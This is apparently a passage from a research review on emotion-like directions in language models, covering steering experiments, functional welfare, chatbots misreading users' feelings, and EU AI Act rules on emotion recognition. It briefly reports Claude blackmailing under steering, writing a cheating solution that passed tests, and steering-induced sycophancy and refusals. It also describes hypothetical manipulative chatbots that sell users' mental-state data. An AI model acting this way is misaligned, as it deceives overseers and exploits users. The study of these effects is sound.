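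Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along their valence and arousal axes. Changing arousal affected how often the model refused requests, while steering along random directions had little effect. Arousal also affected how often Llama agreed with users' opinions. On political questions, it agreed 78 percent of the time without steering, 61 percent at lower arousal and 84 percent at higher arousal. This seems to conflict with the results for Claude, where "calm" increased sycophancy. The difference may be because calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal, but the tests also differed, since Llama answered multiple-choice questions and Claude wrote its own replies.

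Sun and colleagues tested their explanation by freezing the scores of a small set of words typical of refusing or complying while Llama wrote. This greatly weakened both the ordinary behavior and the effect of steering, while freezing random words had no effect. The result shows that the behavior needs those words, but not that steering acts on them directly. Steering could change an earlier step in the computation, and Llama would still need those words to refuse or comply. They acknowledge that steering may also affect planning or attention.

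The two explanations make different predictions when steering stops before the model answers and the answer has no emotional tone. If steering only raises the scores of certain words as the model writes them, it should have no effect in this case. The change in Claude's preferences is evidence against this explanation, because the researchers steered only the descriptions of the activities and Claude answered with the letter A or B. Each activity appeared in both positions, so making one letter more likely could not have raised an activity's ranking.

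*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) provides a stricter test. The researchers steered seven models in a pleasant or unpleasant direction while the models processed one of two zones, then had them choose between the zones. Steering affected the choice partly through the text the models wrote under it. To isolate the rest of the effect, the researchers kept the text the same and changed only whether the models' stored activations came from a steered or an unsteered run. The stored activations still shifted the choice in the expected direction. Most of the models could also repeat the earlier passage accurately, so steering had not simply garbled their record of it.

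Word likelihood therefore can't fully explain these choices, though it may explain much of the effect on refusals. It's still unclear whether it explains the effect on blackmail, because Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude throughout the test. They could check by steering only while Claude reads the emails and stopping before it starts to reason. If blackmail still increased, steering would have changed something that lasted beyond its immediate effect on words.

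### A direction learned from reward

All of these directions came from emotional language. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) started instead from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outcomes and penalizing others. They had language models move through a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. In the main version, reaching a ruler brought a reward, reaching a card index brought a penalty, and receipts marked the ordinary path. The models received text describing the squares next to them and answered only with N, E, S or W.

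After training, the researchers averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of square. They computed the reward direction as

*v*_reward = *a*_reward − (*a*_penalty + *a*_path) / 2

and the penalty direction in the same way. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions. Part of this follows from the method. If the three averages were equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, the formula would give a cosine similarity of −0.5 even if reward and penalty were not opposites. *functional wellbeing*, an outside re-run of the experiment, reports −0.54, which is barely past that point. The original result is stronger, because Han and colleagues also measured both directions relative to the path alone, which would give +0.5 for the same triangle, and found that they still pointed opposite ways.

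Steering with the penalty direction also affected tasks unrelated to mazes. The models described themselves more negatively, expressed less confidence in their answers, refused more requests and kept interrupting their reasoning to start again. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Swapping the emoji made little difference, so the effects did not depend on a hidden association with rulers or card indexes.

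The same directions also worked in models that had never seen the maze, including some trained only to predict text. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning "recruited, rather than created" the axis. Reward may not be essential, since most of the effects persisted when they trained the models on examples instead.

The axis also separates pleasant emotion concepts from unpleasant ones, which it hardly did when the researchers computed it from activations recorded before maze training. But Williams reports that its cosine similarity with the main valence component is only 0.12, so about 1.4 percent of its squared length lies along that component. Both can be true because most of the axis may lie outside the space in which the emotions differ.

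Han and colleagues interpret the axis as "functional welfare," an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals. In appraisal theory, this estimate would be an evaluation that helps produce an emotion, not the emotion itself. Williams similarly argues that a chess player can track a worsening position without feeling bad about it. People also enjoy an unexpected pleasant smell without having had any goal.

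### A feeling, a judgment or a role?

Pleasure and displeasure also motivate people to want more or less of something. The closest evidence for this in language models comes from *AI Wellbeing*, in which Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending a conversation. The models were more likely to use it in the kinds of conversation they tended to report as making them less happy, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others.

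Another explanation, from Williams, is that models may have learned that certain conversations are inappropriate, which could lead them to end those conversations and also to report being unhappy with them. Ren and colleagues could read the models' preferences from a direction in their activations, but they did not test whether steering along that direction makes a model end a conversation, or whether a model would try to prolong one it rated highly.

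People can also respond to displeasure by changing the feeling itself, for example by taking a painkiller for a headache without treating its cause. Ren's, Han's and Sofroniew's teams did not test whether a model would do anything similar. Ending a conversation is ambiguous evidence, because it removes both the cause and any state the cause produced.

Williams also argues that a person's pleasure or pain has to be that person's own. Claude uses the same directions for whoever is speaking, which would make sense if they represented beliefs about a character's emotions. An author can likewise let a character's fear shape the next line of dialogue without feeling afraid. Williams grants that some other mechanism researchers haven't found might treat the Assistant's emotions differently.

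In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers steered Qwen2.5 7B with a direction for pain and asked how it felt. Its answers read as sadness 69 percent of the time. When they asked the steered model about someone else's neutral passage about a kitchen table, its answers read as sadness 77 percent of the time. The steering evidently affected the model's answers whatever the subject, so a gloomy self-report is poor evidence that the model had detected a state of its own.

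People in a bad mood also judge ambiguous things more negatively, so an effect on unrelated text could resemble a mood. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) adapted several tests of such effects from psychology. In some, a steered model completes an ambiguous situation or invents a personal memory, and GPT-4o labels the emotion in the result. But steering that only made sad words more likely would also produce sad memories. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering shifts a vision-language model's threshold for judging something hazardous. Fear could have this effect on a person, but a general tendency to say "dangerous" could also produce it. A better test would have the model choose between neutral symbols whose meanings it had learned earlier.

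### Changes in processing

Better evidence of this kind would probably not satisfy Goldenberg and Gross, because they define emotion partly by how it reorganizes the mind. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions, improves memory for emotional material, and motivates people to avoid or escape a threat. Anger motivates confrontation, and positive emotions broaden attention. These changes last longer than a reflex and usually fade when the situation resolves. Goldenberg and Gross regard them as part of the emotion, not its consequences.

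They argue that nothing comparable happens in Claude. An emotion direction changes the output as any other information in the context would, and each forward pass (one run through all the layers, which produces one new token) is "computationally fixed in its structure." They do not require a body or conscious feeling for emotion. In their view, a group of people can show collective fear if its attention narrows and its decisions speed up for as long as the threat lasts.

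The claim about forward passes is largely right about the architecture, but it does not rule out narrowed attention. Attention weights depend on the current activation, so adding a fear direction can change them without changing the architecture. Researchers could measure narrowing with entropy, which Lee and colleagues used to find selective neurons. The entropy of a head's attention weights is 1.39 if it divides its attention equally among four tokens, but 0.59 if it gives 85 percent to a word about a threat and 5 percent to each of the others. Sofroniew and colleagues did not report such a measurement, so whether fear narrows Claude's attention is unknown.

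### Models that reason over many steps

A bigger problem with the claim about speed is that a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token requires another pass. Each pass has a fixed number of steps, but the model can decide sooner by writing fewer tokens. The best reply to Goldenberg and Gross is that they should look for reorganization over the whole run.

Internal directions can alter how long a model deliberates in such a run or how it checks its work. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering toward confidence shortened responses by 8.4 to 20.0 percent but lowered accuracy on harder problems. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), increasing a feature for conversational style made a model challenge its earlier approaches and improved its accuracy. Reducing the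 feature made the reasoning flat, with no internal debate. Neither confidence nor conversational style is one of the emotions Goldenberg and Gross discuss, but the penalty direction from the maze is closer to an emotion, and it also made models backtrack.

Emotion directions can affect deliberation too. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compared emotional steering only during a model's reasoning with steering during both the reasoning and the final answer. The effects were broadly similar in several tests of choices under risk, which suggests that much of the influence passed through the reasoning. The comparison was preliminary and used one fairly strong steering setting. The steered reasoning may also have contained emotional words that influenced the answer, so the result doesn't rule out Sun's explanation.

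Some results also look like emotional episodes that develop over time. On the adding task, Claude's "desperate" score rose as its attempts failed, fell when its cheating solution passed the tests, and partly rose again while it checked the solution. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* describes work by Soligo and colleagues in which Gemma 3 acted increasingly distressed as users kept rejecting its answers. In both cases, the model could have been reacting afresh to a growing record of failure. The two-zone experiment is better evidence of persistence because the effect outlasted the steering even when the text was the same.

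So the fixed structure of a forward pass does not rule out the kind of reorganization Goldenberg and Gross have in mind, but they are right that the experiments on Claude did not demonstrate it. Fear changes a person's deliberation, persistence and conduct together, whereas in neural networks these changes have mostly appeared in separate experiments, with different models and directions.

Researchers could look for all of these effects in one experiment. They would steer a reasoning model along a fear direction while it reads about a threat, stop steering, and give it an unrelated task. If the direction works like fear, the model's attention should keep returning to the threat, it should decide sooner and take fewer risks, and these effects should fade once researchers tell it the threat is gone. A direction for the *topic* of fear, taken from calm encyclopedia articles about phobias, would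 be a good control. It might also draw attention to words about danger, but it should not make the model decide sooner or avoid risks.

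## What do the mismatches mean for systems that must read their users?

A chatbot has to judge what its users feel, whether or not its own emotion representations work like emotions. Suppose two users, Nadia and Paul, each write "I feel guilty." Nadia repeated a friend's secret at work, and the friend lost a promotion. She can apologize and perhaps undo some of the damage. Paul was asleep in the back seat of a car when a truck hit it and killed the friend who was driving, and he could not have prevented the crash.

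In Smith and Ellsworth's data, people felt guilty when they held themselves responsible for something bad. A model with only this typical representation of guilt would treat both users as if they had done wrong, and would suggest apologizing, making amends and learning from the mistake. That advice is reasonable for Nadia but could be cruel to Paul, because even telling him to forgive himself implies that he did something that needs forgiving. If the model instead detected that Paul wasn't responsible, it might make the opposite mistake of telling him he has no reason to feel guilty and treating the matter as settled.

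Nadia needs help deciding what to say to her friend, without the chatbot excusing what she did. Paul needs the chatbot to acknowledge his loss, avoid assigning blame and find out what troubles him most, which might be that he was asleep, that he lived, or that the trip was his idea. If he seems at risk of harming himself, he also needs to hear how to get urgent help.

*Too Categorical to be Human* raises this worry in general terms. A model that represents guilt through one typical pattern may give feedback that suits guilt in general but not the particular user. The paper measured how little models' ratings of an emotion vary between situations, but it did not test their replies, so harm to someone like Paul is an inference.

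### Errors on people's own words

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models misread what people say about their own feelings. The team collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which the writers named their own emotions, in phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word. They hid the emotion words, 251 different ones, and had 14 language models fill them in.

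An exact match is a strict test, since someone who wrote "scared" could just as well have written "afraid." The researchers therefore also used a lexicon that records whether people associate a word with each of eight basic emotions and with positive or negative sentiment. They counted two words as a lexicon match only if all ten entries agreed.

| Model | Exact word | Lexicon match | Lexicon match after seeing four similar posts |
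|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 38.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.8% | 34.1% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 33.8% | 35.6% |
| RoBERTa base | 31.8% | 36.9% | – |

Even GPT-4o got at least one entry wrong more than half the time. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The test also partly measures skill at guessing missing words. RoBERTa, trained to fill in blanks, nearly matched GPT-4o with only 125 million parameters.

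When GPT-4o names a different emotion from the one the writer named, its answer is often still plausible. Shu and colleagues took 213 posts on which GPT-4o's word and the writer's word had different lexicon entries, and asked three emotion experts to choose between the words without telling them which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. They agreed unanimously on only 36.2 percent of the posts. When they chose the writer's word, their most common reason was that it fitted the surrounding text better. They more often credited the model's word with being specific or matching textbook definitions.

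Some of the errors seem to result from overly sharp categories. The best models overused "anxious" and "frustrated" for feelings that people described as restless, agitated, disheartened or demoralized. A chatbot that makes the same substitution might offer breathing exercises to someone who has lost hope in a project, although this effect on advice is an inference from the measured substitutions.

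Models also tended to understate intensity, choosing "angry" where the writer was furious and "afraid" where the writer was terrified. The lexicon gives "angry" and "furious" identical entries, so the lexicon match doesn't count that error. Models also erred in the other direction, writing "grateful," which the researchers consider the deeper feeling, for "thankful."

*Too Categorical to be Human* found a similar pattern. Models rated the same unpleasant situations as less effortful and less aversive when asked about another person than when asked to imagine themselves in them. A chatbot reading a user is always judging someone else's situation, so it might underestimate how bad that situation is. But the study compares two sets of answers from the same models, and it doesn't show which set is closer to how people feel. If chatbots do underestimate distress, they will probably reply too mildly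 or mention urgent help too late.

### What a single message leaves out

Claude's emotion scores mostly follow whoever is speaking in the current passage, and the model seems to retrieve earlier feelings only when they become relevant. If Paul describes the crash and, twenty messages later, asks for help with a toast at the wedding of the dead driver's sister, a person who had listened to him would still have the crash in mind. A model has the information in the conversation but may not retrieve it, and might then suggest a joke about road trips.

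For 1,000 posts, Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4o either a segment of about 350 words or the full post, which was about 1,000 words longer on average. The lexicon match was 40.4 percent with the segment and 40.6 percent with the full post. Either the extra text contained little useful information about the feeling or GPT-4o didn't use it, so the wedding toast failure remains hypothetical.

The available data also come mostly from English speakers in a few countries. The people who rated situations for *Too Categorical to be Human* all lived in the United States, and Shu and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, and from North America and Europe. A chatbot may therefore misread people who learned other norms for guilt or for talking about it, though this too is an inference, because neither study compared error rates between cultures. Telling the model where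 a user comes from is probably not enough, because giving the models nationality personas left the structure of their ratings essentially unchanged. Parks and colleagues add that a system could serve the majority well and still fail others, such as neurodivergent users.

A text chatbot also can't hear Paul's voice shake as he says he is fine. Parks and colleagues point out that evidence of emotion is spread across the face, voice, timing and behavior, so a text-only test measures a narrower skill, which they call "linguistic affective competence." A camera might not help much, because facial movements are unreliable signals of what someone feels. Hearing his voice might reveal more, but a system could misread it too.

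Misreading a feeling can lead a model to misjudge an intention. If Paul writes "I killed my best friend," a model that takes this as a confession might refuse to continue or bring up lawyers. If another user says they feel guilty about hurting an ex-partner and need her new address to apologize, a model that associates guilt with making amends might trust the request and help a stalker. Both examples are invented, and the closest measured result is Kwon's finding that Qwen2.5 3B sometimes gave unwanted feedback even though a probe could read from its activations what the user wanted.

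### Asking, and keeping more than one reading

The simplest remedy is for the system to ask the user. Shu and colleagues observe that people rarely have to guess a feeling from one written account, because a friend or therapist can ask clarifying questions. Asking "What happened?" would quickly distinguish Nadia from Paul. But questions take time, too many feel like an interrogation, and some people don't know what they feel or don't want to say.

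To decide when a question is worth asking, a system can keep several readings and give each a probability. Suppose 80 percent of users who say they feel guilty have caused some harm and 20 percent haven't. The user then mentions a crash, which 5 percent of those who caused harm would do and 30 percent of the others. The probability that this user caused harm is now

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.40

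Suppose also that advising an innocent person to make amends does 10 units of harm, reassuring someone who should make amends does 4, and asking a question costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the user caused harm, the expected costs are

advice to make amends: 10(1 − *p*)
reassurance: 4*p*
question: 1

At *p* = 0.40, these come to 6, 1.6 and 1, so the chatbot should ask. With these values, asking is best when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.90. A chatbot that acted only on the most likely reading would reassure this user and be wrong 40 percent of the time.

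The method depends on accurate probabilities, and a model that represents guilt too narrowly may not produce them. If it put *p* at 0.95, the expected loss from giving advice would be only 0.5, so it would never ask Paul what happened.

### Using geometry to flag uncertain answers

Choi and Weber developed a way to estimate from a model's activations how likely its answer is to be right. They had already trained a classifier for each pair of emotions. Such a classifier divides the activation space with a flat boundary, and the distance of an activation *h* from that boundary is

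*d* = (*w* · *h* + *b*) / |*w*|

where *w* and *b* are the classifier's learned weights. The sign shows which side of the boundary *h* is on. With *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −5, for instance, an activation of (3, 4) has a distance of 4, while (1, 1) has a distance of only 0.4.

When a model named the wrong emotion for a Reddit comment, its activation tended to lie close to the boundary between its answer and the correct label. Correct answers tended to lie further away. Choi and Weber therefore trained a second set of classifiers, which convert the distances at all layers into a probability:

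probability that the answer is correct = σ(*c* + Σₗ *a*ₗ *d*ₗ)

Here *d*ₗ is the distance at layer *l*, and *c* and the weights *a*ₗ are set during training. The researchers used 60 percent of the data for training, 20 percent for calibrating the probabilities and 20 percent for testing.

| Model | Accuracy from always guessing the commoner outcome | Accuracy from distances | AUROC | Calibration error |
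|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.4% | 77.6% | 0.813 | 0.011 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.2% | 85.7% | 0.871 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.6% | 80.1% | 0.822 | 0.011 |

The baselines are high because the models usually named the wrong emotion, so always predicting "wrong" works fairly well. For Gemma, the distances reduced the detector's mistakes from about 31 to 22 per 100 answers. The Mistral baseline of 82.2 percent doesn't match the paper's counts of 5,254 correct and 15,216 incorrect answers, which imply 74.3 percent.

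Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of answers that are correct. The low values are useful for decisions like the one about Paul, but a detector could achieve them by giving every answer a probability equal to the model's overall success rate, even if it couldn't tell which answers were correct. The AUROC values show that the distances do help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

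A chatbot could not use the method exactly as the researchers tested it, because for each wrong answer they measured the distance to the boundary with the *correct* emotion, which a chatbot wouldn't know. It would have to compare its answer with every other emotion, and this might make the detector less accurate. The correct labels also came from outside raters, and the researchers kept only comments with a single label on which several raters agreed. The detector therefore predicts whether a model will agree with readers about fairly clear comments, not what the writer felt.

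Even a perfect version would not distinguish Nadia from Paul. Both feel guilty, so the model's label would be right for both, and their activations might lie far from any boundary with another emotion. A system would need to estimate something more specific than guilt, such as whether the user is responsible for what happened.

### Training on varied appraisals, and watching the model's assumptions

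Developers could try to broaden a model's concept of guilt by training it on many people's appraisals of many situations. If they trained it to predict the average rating of each situation, it would learn nothing about how people differ. It would need to learn the whole spread of ratings, preferably with some information about who gave each one.

*Fluent but Unfeeling* offers some indirect support for learning from examples. Seeing four similar posts raised GPT-4o's lexicon match from 38.8 to 43.6 percent, but four random posts raised it to 42.2 percent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on seeing similar experiences. GPT-4o may mainly have learned which words Reddit writers use. Asking models to think step by step did not help and made most of them worse.

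The ratings behind *Too Categorical to be Human* come from only 72 people, too few for this kind of training. A model might also learn to give varied answers without learning when they are appropriate, as happened when researchers assigned it personalities. A good test would hold out both people and situations. After reading a little about a new person, the model should predict that person's appraisal of a new situation better than the group's average does.

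A system could also monitor what the model has assumed about the user. Tak and colleagues trained probes for appraisals such as responsibility. If such a probe showed that a model was treating Paul as responsible for the crash, the system could hold back its draft and ask a question instead. The assumption might be hard to spot in the draft, since "be kind to yourself, everyone makes mistakes" sounds supportive.

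A responsibility probe would be more useful here than an emotion direction, because the "guilty" direction could be active for both users. In Claude, emotion scores just before a reply also mostly reflect the reply. But developers would have to show that the probe detects more than words such as "my fault," and it can't reveal anything the user hasn't told the model. Tak and colleagues used their probes to study how models infer emotions and did not test them as monitors of a chatbot.

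### What better reading would make possible

A system that reads people well can also exploit them. Parks and colleagues, in work funded by the AI company Inflection AI, describe a chatbot that secretly collects data about its users' mental states and sells the data to advertisers, or that steers unhappy users toward products marketed as comforting. It could also encourage sad users to rely on it instead of building relationships with other people. For Nadia, the obvious risk is that people who feel guilty may be easier to talk into paying for something.

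Shu and colleagues worry that greater emotional intelligence could make models more persuasive, especially with vulnerable people. Models also tend to flatter, so a model that detects what a user doesn't want to hear may leave it out. If Paul would benefit from a support group but dislikes the idea, a model that detects his reluctance might drop the subject. Researchers have seen a related conflict in Claude, where strengthening the "loving" direction increased sycophancy. These concerns are about possible harm to users and are not based on measurements of it.

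Some remedies also increase privacy risks. To remember Paul's loss months later, a chatbot has to keep a record of it, and a monitor that tracks users' feelings creates data that someone could misuse. Asking users how they feel is better for privacy because they can decide what to disclose, although the company may still store their answers.

### Does a helpful reply need a humanlike concept?

One could object that a model doesn't need to represent emotions as people do in order to read its users. Parks and colleagues define the relevant skills as sensing emotional cues, explaining them, responding well and adapting, none of which requires the system to feel anything. They also mention psychiatric service dogs, which can help their handlers by noticing changes in scent or facial expression. A dog can presumably do this without a human concept of panic. *Too Categorical to be Human* notes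 that uniformity suits repetitive work such as labeling the emotions in large collections of text, where people's judgments vary. And the experts in Shu's study slightly preferred GPT-4o's words to the writers' own.

As the objection says, the structure doesn't have to be humanlike, but a system does have to preserve the differences that change what a good reply would be, such as the difference between Nadia and Paul. A service dog can calm both without knowing why they are upset, but a chatbot that gives advice needs to know why. The experts' preference doesn't settle this, because they judged single words rather than replies, and the feelings weren't their own. A model could also please most users while consistently failing the same atypical ones.

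Researchers could test how much the narrow concepts matter by collecting accounts of typical and atypical guilt and asking the people who wrote them to rate the models' replies. The mismatch would matter little for conversation if models with narrow concepts served both groups equally well. But if they mainly failed the people with atypical guilt, the problem would be hidden in average satisfaction scores.

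### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition according to the kind of data a system uses. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or way of moving. The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from such data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of a call center that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger.

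According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban applies to hiring and school admissions, and the medical exception doesn't allow employers to monitor staff for stress or burnout. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may check whether a pilot is tired. The ban mentions only emotions, although the definition of an emotion recognition system also includes intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore thinks inferring intentions may be legal, while the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too.

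The ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text, and a system that uses only text doesn't meet the definition of an emotion recognition system. These rules therefore don't apply when a chatbot guesses Paul's feelings from what he types, but they do apply if it infers distress from his trembling voice. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers inferring emotions from keystrokes. An employer therefore may not infer a worker's mood from their typing patterns, but this ban doesn't stop the employer from inferring it from the content of their messages. Data protection law can still limit what the employer does with those messages.

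The Act justifies its ban partly by the limited reliability of emotion recognition and partly by the unequal power between employers and workers, or schools and students. Both reasons also apply to text. Models often failed to match writers' own descriptions of their emotions, and the power is just as unequal. But a ban that included text would be hard to apply, because even an ordinary AI assistant in an office has to guess how an upset employee feels to answer well.

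Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but regulated. The European Commission (2026) classes every emotion recognition system as high-risk unless the ban covers it. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidelines include in this category smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

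Organizations that use emotion recognition must also tell people about it, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain. They must tell everyone, including children, by the time of first exposure. For example, a video game that reads players' faces could show a pop-up before it starts. The Act doesn't require the notice to say why people's emotions are being read, though data protection law may. Some law enforcement uses are exempt, and giving notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal system legal.

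The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but kept the ban on emotion inference and the duty to inform people.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition systems | December 2, 2027 |
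| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Apart from systems intended for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market before December 2, 2027 has to meet the new requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that starts selling a voice-based emotion detector in 2026 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting them, as long as nobody uses it in ways the ban forbids.
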